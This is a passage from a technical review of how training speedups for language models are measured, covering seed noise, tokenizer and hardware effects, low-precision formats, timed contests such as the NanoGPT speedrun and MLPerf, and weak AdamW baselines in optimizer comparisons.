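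Researchers often put an interval on the multiple by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample of their runs, allowing repeats, refit the curve, and do this many times. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports 95% intervals from 1,000 such samples for the tokens that new architectures save. The interval reflects the scatter of the runs around the curve, but it can be too narrow if the curve has the wrong shape.

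### Seed noise and error bars

Training the same recipe twice gives slightly different losses, because the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the text. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five seeds. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0027 nats at the best settings, and up to three times as large at high learning rates or small batch sizes. The limited size of their validation set added only about 0.0006 nats of error.

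Other measurements vary widely:

- For a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats.
- Karypis and colleagues found at most 0.0020 for models of 217 million parameters, and 0.0004 for their new method at 608 million.
- *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 1 billion tokens of text. Across three different samples of text, the standard deviation ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0032, depending on the batch size and other settings.

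Noise may therefore shrink in larger models, but three to five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Runs with the same seed may still reach different losses, because parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) estimates that the losses of runs with the same settings can differ by 0.1%, or about 0.0025 nats at a loss of 2.5, and advises ignoring smaller differences.

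The error bar on a multiple comes from the error in the loss gap. If each recipe has one run and both losses have a standard deviation of σ, the gap has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With σ at 0.0027, two standard deviations come to 0.0076 nats, so if the measured gap is 0.01, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0024 to 0.0176. Applying the token-ratio formula to both ends of that range gives the range for the multiple.

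| Standard deviation of one run | 0.01 nats at 20 billion tokens (1.08x) | 0.01 nats at 160 billion tokens (1.18x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0027 nats | 1.02x to 1.15x | 1.04x to 1.36x |
| 0.0004 nats | 1.07x to 1.09x | 1.16x to 1.21x |

These ranges are illustrative, because they use noise estimates from smaller models and treat the baseline curve as exact. They still show that longer training makes the multiple more sensitive to noise, because each additional token lowers the loss less. Running each recipe three times would narrow the widest range from 1.04x–1.36x to about 1.10x–1.28x. For a gap of 0.1 nats, seed noise affects the multiple much less than the choice of curve does.

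Giving both recipes the same seed should cancel some of the noise. Karypis and colleagues did this and argue that the gap varied far less than the individual losses, but their figures give weaker support. At 217 million parameters, the gap had a standard deviation of 0.0019 nats, about the same as the loss of a single run. The new method still won with every seed, and its average lead of 0.0066 nats was more than three times that deviation. Fixing only the text order is unlikely to help much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing just the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.0076, nearly as high as changing both the weights and the text order.

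### Training loss, validation loss and benchmarks

Training loss is measured on the text the model is learning from, and validation loss on text held back for testing. The two are usually close when a model sees each document once, because every training batch is new to it when the loss is measured. If the run repeats its text, the model can memorise some of it, and the training loss may fall faster than the validation loss. A multiple based on training loss would then include memorisation in the recipe's measured speedup.

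Two recipes with the same loss can have different benchmark scores. Loss averages over every token, including many that have little to do with answering questions, while a multiple-choice score changes only when a different answer becomes the most likely one. A recipe's gain in tokens can therefore differ from one benchmark to the next.

In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, Lion and Sophia on 2.7-billion-parameter models. Each run processed 60 billion tokens on 16 GPUs. They tuned the learning rate and a few other settings separately for each optimizer on 50-million-parameter models, then used those settings for the large models. In their summary, Sophia had the lowest training and validation losses, Lion used the fewest GPU-hours, and AdamW had the best benchmark scores.

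The three results do not all come from the same conditions. When the model was trained on 60 billion tokens once, AdamW had the lowest losses and the best benchmark scores. Sophia had the lowest loss when the model was trained on 12 billion tokens five times, but AdamW still had higher benchmark accuracy. Those runs are the clearest case here of a lower loss without higher benchmark accuracy.

Lion used the fewest GPU-hours to process the fixed 60 billion tokens, but this doesn't compare the optimizers at equal loss. On single-pass text, Lion's loss fell fastest early on, so a target loss from that part of the run would have favoured it. Lion then fell behind and never reached AdamW's final loss within the budget.

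All three optimizers performed similarly, and Schlotthauer and colleagues had enough compute for only one seed for each run, so some of the rankings could change if they repeated the experiment. The study is stronger evidence that the winner can depend on the measure than that any one optimizer is best.

Benchmark scores can differ a lot between random seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found that accuracy on many tests varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed. Loss on Wikipedia text was relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the new method's effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds, so a single run could have shown either an improvement or a decline.

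Averaging scores over several tests reduces the variation between runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 160-billion-token run on three different sets of text. Scores on one test varied by 1.7 points across the three runs, while the average over ten tests varied by 0.2. The runs shared their first 90%, however, so separate runs would probably differ more.

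Another option is to measure the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, which changes smoothly even when the model's choice of answer does not. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a curve to this loss for each benchmark, and another to validation loss. Each curve can give its own multiple, and if the multiples differ widely, no single figure describes the gain.

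### Different tokenizers and different text

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers make tokens of different lengths. Longer tokens are harder to predict but cover more text, so the loss per token is not comparable. Researchers convert it to bits per byte, which spreads the loss over the bytes of the original text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss in nats per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}$$

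Suppose model A has a loss of 2.80 nats per token with tokens that average 4.0 bytes, and model B has a loss of 3.00 nats per token with tokens that average 4.5 bytes. B predicts the text better, because its loss is 0.96 bits per byte and A's is 1.01, even though A has the lower loss per token.

The horizontal axis of the loss curve needs converting too. In this example, 100 billion of B's tokens contain 12.5% more text than 100 billion of A's, so a ratio of token counts would reflect both the recipe's efficiency and the length of its tokens. Measuring training in bytes of text or in FLOPs is fairer. The number of parameters can also depend on the tokenizer, because a larger vocabulary needs more. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) keeps its comparisons consistent by fitting its curves to the main model's parameters, excluding those that convert text to and from the model's internal form.

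Training losses on different text are not directly comparable, even in bits per byte. Computer code, for example, is often more predictable than conversation, so a recipe with more code in its data can have a lower training loss without producing a better model. Both models have to be tested on the same held-out text, and a recipe has an advantage if its training data resembles that text. *Olmo Hybrid* averages the loss over 11 sources, including books, Reddit, Wikipedia and scientific papers, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The average still depends on how much weight the evaluation chooses to give each kind of text.

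## From steps to hours: hardware, throughput and timed contests

A recipe that needs half the baseline's tokens halves the training time only if the chips process its tokens at the same rate. That rate depends on the recipe, the software and the hardware. A new number format, for instance, leaves the FLOPs per token unchanged but can shorten the run, or lengthen it if the model learns less from each token.

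### The parts of an hour

Dividing a run's FLOPs by the speed of the chips gives its length:

$$\text{seconds} = \frac{6ND}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The peak rate is the most operations per second that one chip can perform in theory. Utilisation, or MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), is the share of that peak that a run uses for useful model computation.

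nanochat, an open-source project for training small chat models, keeps a leaderboard of the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One run performed 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in 10,949 seconds on eight H100 GPUs. That is about 494 trillion operations per second on each GPU, or 50% of the H100's peak of 989 trillion in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format.

The chips lose the other half partly by waiting for numbers to arrive from memory and by performing small operations that use the fast matrix-multiplication units poorly. They also spend time running the optimizer and exchanging results.

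The optimizer does the same amount of work per step whatever the batch size, so its share of the total shrinks as the batch grows. Muon processes each update with a few rounds of matrix multiplications, usually five. For a weight matrix of m by n entries, where m is the smaller side, one round takes at most about 6nm² operations. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6nmB operations. Five rounds therefore increase the arithmetic by a fraction of at most about 5m/B, which fits the proportionality to m/B in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*. If m is 2,048, the increase is at most about 8% for a batch of 128,000 tokens and 0.06% for a batch of 16 million.

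The overhead can be larger than that. If 128 chips share the batch of 16 million tokens and each one computes the whole update, each chip processes only 125,000 tokens per update, and the overhead is back at about 8%. Dividing the matrices among the chips avoids this repeated computation but requires more communication.

Chips that process different parts of a batch must also combine their gradients at every step. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight GPUs, gives an idea of how long this takes within one machine. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reproduces a list of the contest's records, in which three successive improvements to this exchange cut the training time from 180.8 to 178.0 seconds, or 1.5%. Links between machines are usually slower than those inside one, so communication can take a larger share of the time in a big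 run.

Utilisation figures are comparable only if they use the same peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports 86.3% of the chip's 16-bit peak for a model that does most of its arithmetic in four-bit numbers. On a chip whose four-bit peak is four times as high, the same run would reach only about 22% of the four-bit peak.

### What each unit hides

| Unit | What it leaves out |
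|---|---|
| Tokens | The arithmetic and time spent on each token |
| Steps | The batch size and the seconds per step |
| FLOPs | Memory access, communication, number format, and how much work can run in parallel |
| Wall-clock time | The number and type of chips, and the quality of the software |
| Device-hours | How long the developer waits, and the speed and price of each chip |

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 shows how far these units can diverge. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Andrej Karpathy, the creator of nanochat, for the original 2019 training run and for a January 2026 nanochat run that scored slightly higher on a set of 22 tests.

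| | 2019 | January 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 TPU v3 | 8 H100 | – |
| Wall-clock time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours | 55x |
| Device-hours | 5,376 | 24.3 | 221x |
| Cost | about $43,000 | about $73 | about 590x |

None of these ratios measures the improvement in the recipe, because the chips are faster too and cost less per hour.

Software alone can also change device-hours a lot. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, estimated how long university researchers would need to reproduce published models on the GPUs they have. They kept each model's batch size, number of steps and other training settings, and looked for the fastest way to run the training. A default implementation took about six times as long as estimates that assumed 100% utilisation. The best execution settings were on average 4.3 times faster than the default.

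Their main example is Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters. They say it can be trained in "3x fewer" GPU-days than the original training run.

| | GPUs | Days | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 64 | 3 | 192 |
| Default settings | 4 A100 | 41 | 164 |
| Best settings | 4 A100 | 18 | 72 |
| Best settings | 8 A100 | 9 | 72 |
| Best settings | 4 H100 | 8 | 32 |

Going from 192 to 72 GPU-days cuts device-hours by a factor of 2.7, but the run takes 18 days instead of 3. A researcher who wanted to try ten ideas in succession would be better off with the original run if cost were not a concern. The recipe did not change, so none of the saving comes from better learning. If the optimised software ran equally well on 64 A100s, the run would finish in a little over a day.

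The last two rows show why GPU-days should be reported with the chip type. Four H100s use fewer than half as many GPU-days as eight A100s and still finish a day earlier. These times are also extrapolations. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few passes and updates on random data and multiplied by the number of steps, so the estimates leave out breakdowns, pauses and slow data loading.

Researchers who use a shared cluster have a further problem, because their runs may land on different machines. Kaddour and colleagues point out that wall-clock time can vary even on one machine, for example with its clock rate or with hidden background processes. They propose reference system time:

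$$\text{reference system time} = \text{steps} \times \text{seconds per step on one agreed machine}$$

"No Train No Gain" averages the seconds per step over 1,000 steps on a reference machine, so the training itself can run on any hardware. If a step takes 0.6 seconds on the reference machine, a run of 100,000 steps counts as 16.7 hours, whether the cluster needed 14 hours or 25. For the BERT tests, the reference machine had an RTX 3090, a GPU made for desktop computers.

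The choice of machine still affects the result. An RTX 3090 has no hardware units for eight-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a recipe that relies on them would show little or no gain there, although it might run much faster on an H100. If the time per step changes during training, as it does with layer stacking, each stage also needs a separate timing.

### Throughput gains and extra tokens

Throughput is the number of tokens a system processes per second. Since time equals tokens divided by throughput, the speed-up in hours at equal loss on the same hardware is

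$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{throughput gain}}{\text{token factor}}$$

The throughput gain is the new recipe's tokens per second divided by the baseline's. The token factor is the number of tokens the new recipe needs divided by the number the baseline needs, the inverse of the token ratio. A recipe that processes tokens 1.5 times as fast but needs 1.2 times as many is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as fast overall.

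Training in four-bit numbers is a good test of the formula because it changes the two factors in opposite directions. In the MXFP4 format, each number has a sign and one of only eight sizes, from 0 to 6, and every block of 32 numbers shares a scale. Chips with suitable hardware multiply such numbers very quickly. But one unusually large number in a block forces a coarse scale on the other 31, and many of them round to zero.

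Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, trained Llama 3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter design, on AMD's MI355X GPUs, with a baseline in the eight-bit format FP8. They counted the tokens each version needed to reach the same validation target. They call the target a perplexity of 3.3, but it is probably a loss of 3.3 nats. A perplexity of 3.3 would be a loss of 1.19 nats, implausibly low for a model of this kind on web text.

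Each layer needs three kinds of matrix multiplication: one for the forward pass, one to carry gradients back to the previous layer, and one to compute the gradients of the weights. Cim and colleagues switched these multiplications to MXFP4 one after another.

| Multiplications in MXFP4 | Extra tokens, plain MXFP4 | Extra tokens with a fixed Hadamard transform |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 8–9% | 8–9% |
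| Forward pass and gradients passed back | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| All three | 26–27% | 8–9% |

A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers within a small group, here 16 of them, so that a single outlier spreads over the whole group before rounding. Because the scaled transform H satisfies HHᵀ = I, applying it to both inputs cancels out:

$$(XH)(WH)^{T} = XHH^{T}W^{T} = XW^{T}$$

Without rounding, the result would be exactly the same as before. Two other remedies, stochastic rounding and giving the transform random signs, prevented the full MXFP4 run from reaching the target.

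With the fixed transform, throughput was 20% higher than with FP8, but the run needed 8–9% more tokens. The net speed-up is therefore 1.10x to 1.11x (1.20 / 1.09 to 1.20 / 1.08). Cim and colleagues report an end-to-end speed-up of "+9–10%", which matches the 9–10% reduction in training time. If plain MXFP4 had the same throughput, its 26–27% extra tokens would make it about 5% slower than FP8.

In the table, the version with all three multiplications in MXFP4 needs fewer extra tokens than the version with two, which is hard to explain except by noise. The net gain is small, and two percentage points of noise equal about a fifth of it. The paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the token counts vary.

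Hu reports a much larger throughput gain, but at equal tokens instead of equal loss. Hu trained 8-billion-parameter models of the Llama 3 family on up to 160 billion tokens and compared their final training losses with that of a BF16 run. The refitted Chinchilla curve from the previous section gives a rough token factor. It predicts a BF16 loss of 2.157 nats after 160 billion tokens. A loss 2.11% higher is 0.046 nats higher, and the BF16 model would have reached that loss after about 83 billion tokens.

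| | Tokens per second per GPU | Throughput gain | Final loss against BF16 | Estimated token factor | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1x | – | 1 | 1x |
| MXFP4 | 37,200 | 1.98x | +2.11% | 1.94 | 1.02x |
| NVIDIA's four-bit format, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44x | +0.87% | 1.34 | 1.08x |

By this estimate, the doubled throughput saves almost no time at equal loss, and the slower of the two four-bit versions reaches the same loss sooner. Hoffmann's original constants give about 1.14x for both versions. The curve comes from other data and another model family, so the last two columns are illustrations, but a 2% gap in loss clearly takes much more training to close this late in a run. Hu also found that other tests ranked the versions differently from training loss.

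Many papers measure either throughput or the effect on learning, but not both. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) measures throughput, and its main comparison finds a gain of about 21% from an eight-bit format. Those runs discard 14 warm-up steps and time the next ten, which is enough to measure speed but not to show much about the final loss. If the eight-bit recipe needed about 21% more tokens to reach the same loss, training would take just as long. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) studies the effect on learning. It reports no speed-up figure because the hardware could only simulate the format, so any timing would have reflected the simulation.

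Some recipes never reach the baseline's loss, so they have no finite token factor. In *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026), switching to FP8 made each training step 1.15x faster, but the loss stopped falling and ended up to 36% above the BF16 loss. The FP8 settings were untuned, so this is weak evidence against FP8, but it does show that faster steps don't save time if the run never reaches the target loss.

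### A frontier instead of a ratio

The formula compares two runs on the same hardware. If a developer can choose how many chips to use, the speed-up can vary with that number.

In the invented example from the section on batch size, the baseline needed 25, 40 and 100 billion tokens at batch sizes of 0.25, 1 and 4 million, while the new recipe needed 21.25, 25 and 40 billion. Suppose the developer uses 16, 64 and 256 chips for those batch sizes. Each chip processes 20,000 tokens per second with the baseline and 19,000 with the new recipe, because the new recipe's optimizer requires more computation.

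| Chips | Baseline hours | New recipe's hours | Speed-up | Baseline chip-hours | New recipe's chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 1.12x | 347 | 311 |
| 64 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 1.52x | 556 | 365 |
| 256 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 2.4x | 1,389 | 585 |

A paper could truthfully report any of the three speed-ups, but comparisons across rows are more useful for planning. With about 350 chip-hours, training takes 21.7 hours with the baseline and 5.7 with the new recipe. Finishing in five or six hours takes almost 1,400 chip-hours with the baseline and 365 with the new recipe. In both cases the advantage is about 3.8x, larger than the speed-up in any single row.

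Essential AI measured such curves in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*. The team trained 500-million-parameter models with AdamW and Muon at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. They used 8 of Google's TPU v5p chips for batches below 1 million tokens and doubled the number in stages, up to 128 for the largest. They plotted the time each optimizer needed to reach each target loss against the number of chips.

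For any number of chips AdamW could use, Muon reached the target loss sooner. This held for both web text and Python code, and at several target losses. These are measured times, so they include the time spent on Muon's extra arithmetic. The team describes its Muon code as quite naive and its AdamW code as a standard, nearly optimal implementation, so a better Muon implementation would probably widen the gap.

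Further runs with 1-billion-parameter models help explain the result. The AdamW-to-Muon token ratio stayed above 1 and did not fall as the batch grew, even beyond the critical batch size, and at some target losses it rose. Since both optimizers need more tokens at large batch sizes, even a constant ratio means that Muon saves more tokens as the batch grows. At a target of 3.2 nats, AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon, whether the model had 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters.

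The frontier has some of the problems described in earlier sections. All runs used a cosine schedule of fixed length, so they must have reached at least some of the target losses partway through the decay. The team searched for learning rates in detail on 100-million-parameter models, then checked those settings at 500 million. An AdamW baseline tuned at each of the 13 batch sizes might have done better, especially at the large ones.

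### The NanoGPT speedrun

Timed contests instead fix the hardware and the target, and entrants may reduce tokens, seconds per token or both. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an entry must reach a validation loss of 3.28 nats on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using one machine with eight H100s. The starting point was Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters.

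Entrants may change the model, the optimizer, the batch size and the code, but not the stream of training and validation text. Because the final loss varies from run to run, an entry must include enough runs to show at the p < 0.01 level that its average loss meets the target of 3.28. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, as in the five-seed test by Ajroldi and colleagues, the average would have to be about 0.0024 nats below the target with ten runs, or 0.001 below it with 40. This requirement stops entrants from submitting one lucky run, but it also means they must train slightly past the target.

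| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1x |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15x |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19x |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 31x |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403x |

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, when the code already combined Muon, eight-bit arithmetic and many changes to the model. Brunborg's list shows that most records after that cut the time by less than 3%. With gains this small, measurement details matter. When the organisers retimed the 21st record with a new timing method and a newer version of PyTorch, the software library it runs on, its time rose from 176 to 180.8 seconds, a 2.7% change that is larger than most of the improvements that followed.

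Some gains also depend on how the contest is scored. One record cut the time from 67.8 to 67.56 seconds by ruling out impossible continuations of a token during validation. This lowers the measured loss without changing the model's weights.

The latest record, by Herman Brunborg, cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. Brunborg uses the machine's CPUs, which earlier entries left mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists the tokens that usually follow a given short sequence. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that recur in the text only a few times, such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, the loss falls from 3.4–4.6 nats to 0.03–0.19, although most of the total gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

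This is a 6x speed-up in wall-clock time, but it depends on a large amount of text. By the rule of 6, eight H100s at their full eight-bit peak could train a 124-million-parameter model on only about 140 million tokens in 6.7 seconds. The table draws on more than a hundred times as much text as that. FLOP counts also miss most of the work, since looking up and counting sequences involves little arithmetic. The method saves time on a machine with idle CPUs and plentiful text, but the record would be a poor guide for a developer who is short of text.

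Before that record, FLOPs were a good guide to the contest's progress. Hans Gundlach, whose analysis of GPT-2's training cost METR cites, had AI models estimate the tokens and FLOPs behind each record. The FLOP estimates fell almost in proportion to the record times. Everything else, including better utilisation and faster number formats, contributed only a factor of about 1.1 to the total speed-up of about 30x.

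The factor is small partly because Karpathy's code was already efficient. A run at 50% utilisation can at most double its speed by using the same arithmetic units better. Gundlach estimates that such improvements contributed a factor of about 2.25 between OpenAI's training of the largest GPT-2 model in 2019 and Karpathy's reproduction in 2024. That figure is very uncertain because it is what remains after dividing out rough guesses about prices and training length. The gap between FLOPs and time was also larger in the speedrun's track for a 350-million-parameter model.

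In April 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the speedrun as evidence of how much AI agents could speed up AI research. METR classified 77 records by 36 contributors. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, accounted for about 21x of the 31x speed-up at that point. Because speed-ups multiply, this leaves about 1.5x for the deeper ideas. Muon was one of these, and it has been far more valuable outside the contest than its share of the speed-up would suggest.

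METR gives four cautions:

- AI models may have seen the winning code, or papers behind it, during their own training, so their contributions may be less original than they look.
- The list of records contains only ideas that worked, and nobody knows how many failed attempts lie behind it.
- What helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help one with 100 billion.
- Pre-training is one part of AI research, and it is unclear how a speed-up there combines with the rest.

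The second and third apply to anyone using the speedrun to judge a recipe. When many people try many ideas against one target, some of the changes they keep will help with that target and little else.

### MLPerf, AlgoPerf and nanochat

Other contests fix different parts of the recipe, so a win in each means something different.

MLPerf Training, run by the industry group MLCommons, mainly compares hardware and software systems. Entrants train a given model to a given quality as fast as they can, using any number of chips. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* explains that entrants repeat each benchmark a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. The averages still vary by roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others.

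MLPerf's organisers try to stop entrants in the Closed division from winning by reaching the target with less data. They train a reference version at several batch sizes and record how much data it needs at each, which gives the reference convergence points. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* describes a program that checks entries against these points and prevents an entry from converging faster than the reference. If an entry reaches the target with less data than the reference needs at the same settings, MLCommons scales up its time in proportion. For example, an entry that needed 9 passes through the data where the reference needed 10 would have its time multiplied by 10/9.

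The reference has to depend on batch size because larger systems usually need larger batches, which require more tokens once they exceed the critical batch size. A single reference for all batch sizes would be too strict for small systems or too lenient for large ones. Adjusting for batch size makes the comparison of throughput fair while still counting the extra tokens needed when using many chips. But a new optimizer that halved the number of tokens would give no advantage in the Closed division. The Open division allows such changes, so its results are harder to compare.

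In AlgoPerf, by contrast, Dahl and colleagues fixed the model, data and hardware, and entrants supply only the training algorithm, which includes the optimizer, its schedule and the way of choosing settings. Entries are scored on how long they take to reach a target on each of several tasks. The original tasks included image classification, speech recognition and translation, and a later version added language modelling. The rules also limit tuning for each task, so an algorithm that works only after a long search for settings does badly. These rules make AlgoPerf the closest of these contests to a controlled test of an optimizer, but an algorithm's speed still depends on the fixed hardware and on how well its code uses that hardware.

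nanochat's leaderboard leaves the most choices open. Entrants have to exceed GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, an average over 22 tests, on eight H100s. Since the target is a test score, they can change the tokenizer, the training text and the size of the model, any of which would make a loss target harder to interpret. They can train a smaller model for longer than is compute-optimal or a larger one for less time, and eight-bit arithmetic is worthwhile if faster steps make up for slightly poorer learning.

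That freedom makes the target noisier. The January 2026 run scored 0.2585, only 0.002 above the threshold, and small differences in test scores can come from the random seed. A gain in CORE may also come from training text that resembles the tests, which helps a run reach that target sooner but may not carry over to other uses.

### What eight GPUs cannot test

A speedrun's chips are all in one machine, while large runs connect thousands of chips. A method that does less arithmetic but exchanges more data could therefore win a speedrun but slow down a large run. Reducing communication might save almost no time on eight GPUs, as the 1.5% from three improvements suggests, but a great deal on 8,000.

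A small cluster also has little use for very large batches. Several speedrun records came from making the batch smaller or keeping it small early in the run. Essential AI's frontier shows that much of Muon's practical value comes from tolerating batches of millions of tokens, which lets more chips work on one run. A contest that fixes the number of chips at eight measures only one point on that frontier.

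Problems that develop slowly do not show up in short runs. The coarse rounding of four-bit and eight-bit formats can do little harm in a run of a few seconds but hold back one that lasts for weeks. Fixed overheads, by contrast, matter more in short runs. Saving one second of start-up time would have improved the original 45-minute record by 0.04%, but would improve the present one by 15%.

Some speedrun ideas still work at larger scale. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon after its debut in the contest. Gundlach found similar total gains for the 124-million- and 350-million-parameter tracks, slightly larger for the smaller model. But those sizes differ by less than a factor of three, and each speedrun record is selected and tested at the same scale. A developer planning a run of several billion parameters would need to remeasure both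 the token factor and the throughput on the chips and at the batch size of the actual run.

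## Weak baselines and shrinking gains: the evidence from optimizers

Claims of a 2x speedup have been tested most thoroughly for optimizers. A new optimizer can usually replace AdamW without any change to the model or the training text, so other groups can repeat the comparison. In the most thorough tests, which tuned AdamW as carefully as the new optimizers, the speedup was at most 1.4x.

### The claims and their baselines

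The first *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* paper (Wen et al., September 2025) lists ten optimizers claimed to train faster than AdamW and examines how each comparison was set up.

| Optimizer | Claim | Baseline or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2x | AdamW's peak learning rate below 0.0006, text not fully shuffled |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW, Block-wise Learning Rate Adam, FOCUS | 2x each | Similar to Sophia's |
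| Muon, as tested by Moonshot | 2x | AdamW's learning rate at 0.0008 to 0.0009 |
| SWAN | 2x | Runs shorter than the Chinchilla ratio |
| Dion | 3x | Runs shorter than the Chinchilla ratio |
| SPlus | 2x | Constant learning rate |
| SOAP | 1.4x | AdamW tuned separately |

These multiples do not all measure the same thing. Sophia's developers claimed a 2x speed-up in steps, compute and hours, while Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, claimed 2x for compute. Wen and colleagues treat the 2x claims in general as claims about steps. The SOAP paper reported at least 40% fewer steps, which is a speed-up of at least 1.67x. The 1.4x in the list may come from reading the 40% saving as a 40% speed-up.

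Sophia's developers did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not shuffle the text completely. This made training unstable at high learning rates, so the best rate they found was low. With full shuffling, AdamW can train stably at a much higher rate. Tuning one setting is therefore not enough if another part of the set-up weakens the baseline.

### How much a weak baseline adds

Many of these comparisons took AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the best rate for AdamW at 130 million parameters was 0.008, about 13 times as high. They found that raising the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters, so an optimizer no faster than well-tuned AdamW could have appeared twice as fast when compared with the old setting.

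Other settings matter too. Wen and colleagues changed AdamW's settings one at a time on a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio. Muon's loss at the same model size and training length was 2.886. The last column below estimates the token ratio that Muon would seem to have against each version of AdamW. The estimate uses a curve through AdamW's final losses at four training lengths and assumes that a bad setting raises the loss by the same amount at every length.

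| AdamW baseline | Final loss | Muon's apparent token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 2.905 | 1.18x |
| Warmup halved to 1,000 steps | 2.910 | 1.24x |
| Learning rate doubled to 0.004 | 2.916 | 1.31x |
| Weight decay halved to 0.1 | 2.916 | 1.31x |
| Batch doubled to 2.1 million tokens | 2.928 | 1.48x |
| No weight decay | 2.946 | 1.80x |

A weight decay of 0.1 is conventional, so a researcher could easily have used that baseline in good faith. Quadrupling the learning rate made the run fail, with a final loss of 7.347.

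### Eleven optimizers with separate tuning

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained at 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. They tuned the hyperparameters in three phases.

In the first, they tuned each optimizer in six settings by changing one hyperparameter at a time, such as the learning rate, weight decay, warmup or batch size. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated this until no change helped. On the 300-million-parameter model, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. Switching from the tuned AdamW to Muon lowered it by about another 0.04, only slightly more than the 0.035 from tuning.

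The second phase covered six more settings but retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or training length. For AdamW these were the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size, and for Muon only the learning rate. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, a full search for every optimizer would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues fitted formulas to the best values found so far and used them to predict the hyperparameters. A full search for AdamW at the Chinchilla ratio improved on the predicted hyperparameters by no more than 0.003 nats.

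The highest speed-up over tuned AdamW was 1.4x, on the smallest model. The optimizers that treat weights as matrices, such as Muon, SOAP and Kron, gave speed-ups of about 1.3x on models of up to 520 million parameters. Those that scale each parameter's update separately, as AdamW does, averaged less than 1.2x. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best speed-ups were about 1.1x.

Muon's lead over AdamW, in nats, shows the decline:

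| Parameters | 1x Chinchilla | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

A small loss gap late in training can still correspond to many tokens, but the gain in the last row is low even after accounting for this. The curve through AdamW's losses gives a token ratio of about 1.18x for the shortest run and 1.10x for the longest.

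The 1.1x figure is uncertain because the final lead of 0.004 nats is barely larger than the 0.003 nats that Wen and colleagues used as their tuning threshold. Errors of up to 0.003 nats in either direction would put the ratio anywhere from 1.02x to 1.19x. In the same setting, Nesterov AdamW, which only changes how AdamW averages recent gradients, finished within 0.001 nats of Muon. Muon's lower loss did not come with a higher average benchmark score, which was 66.98 for Muon and 67.15 for AdamW.

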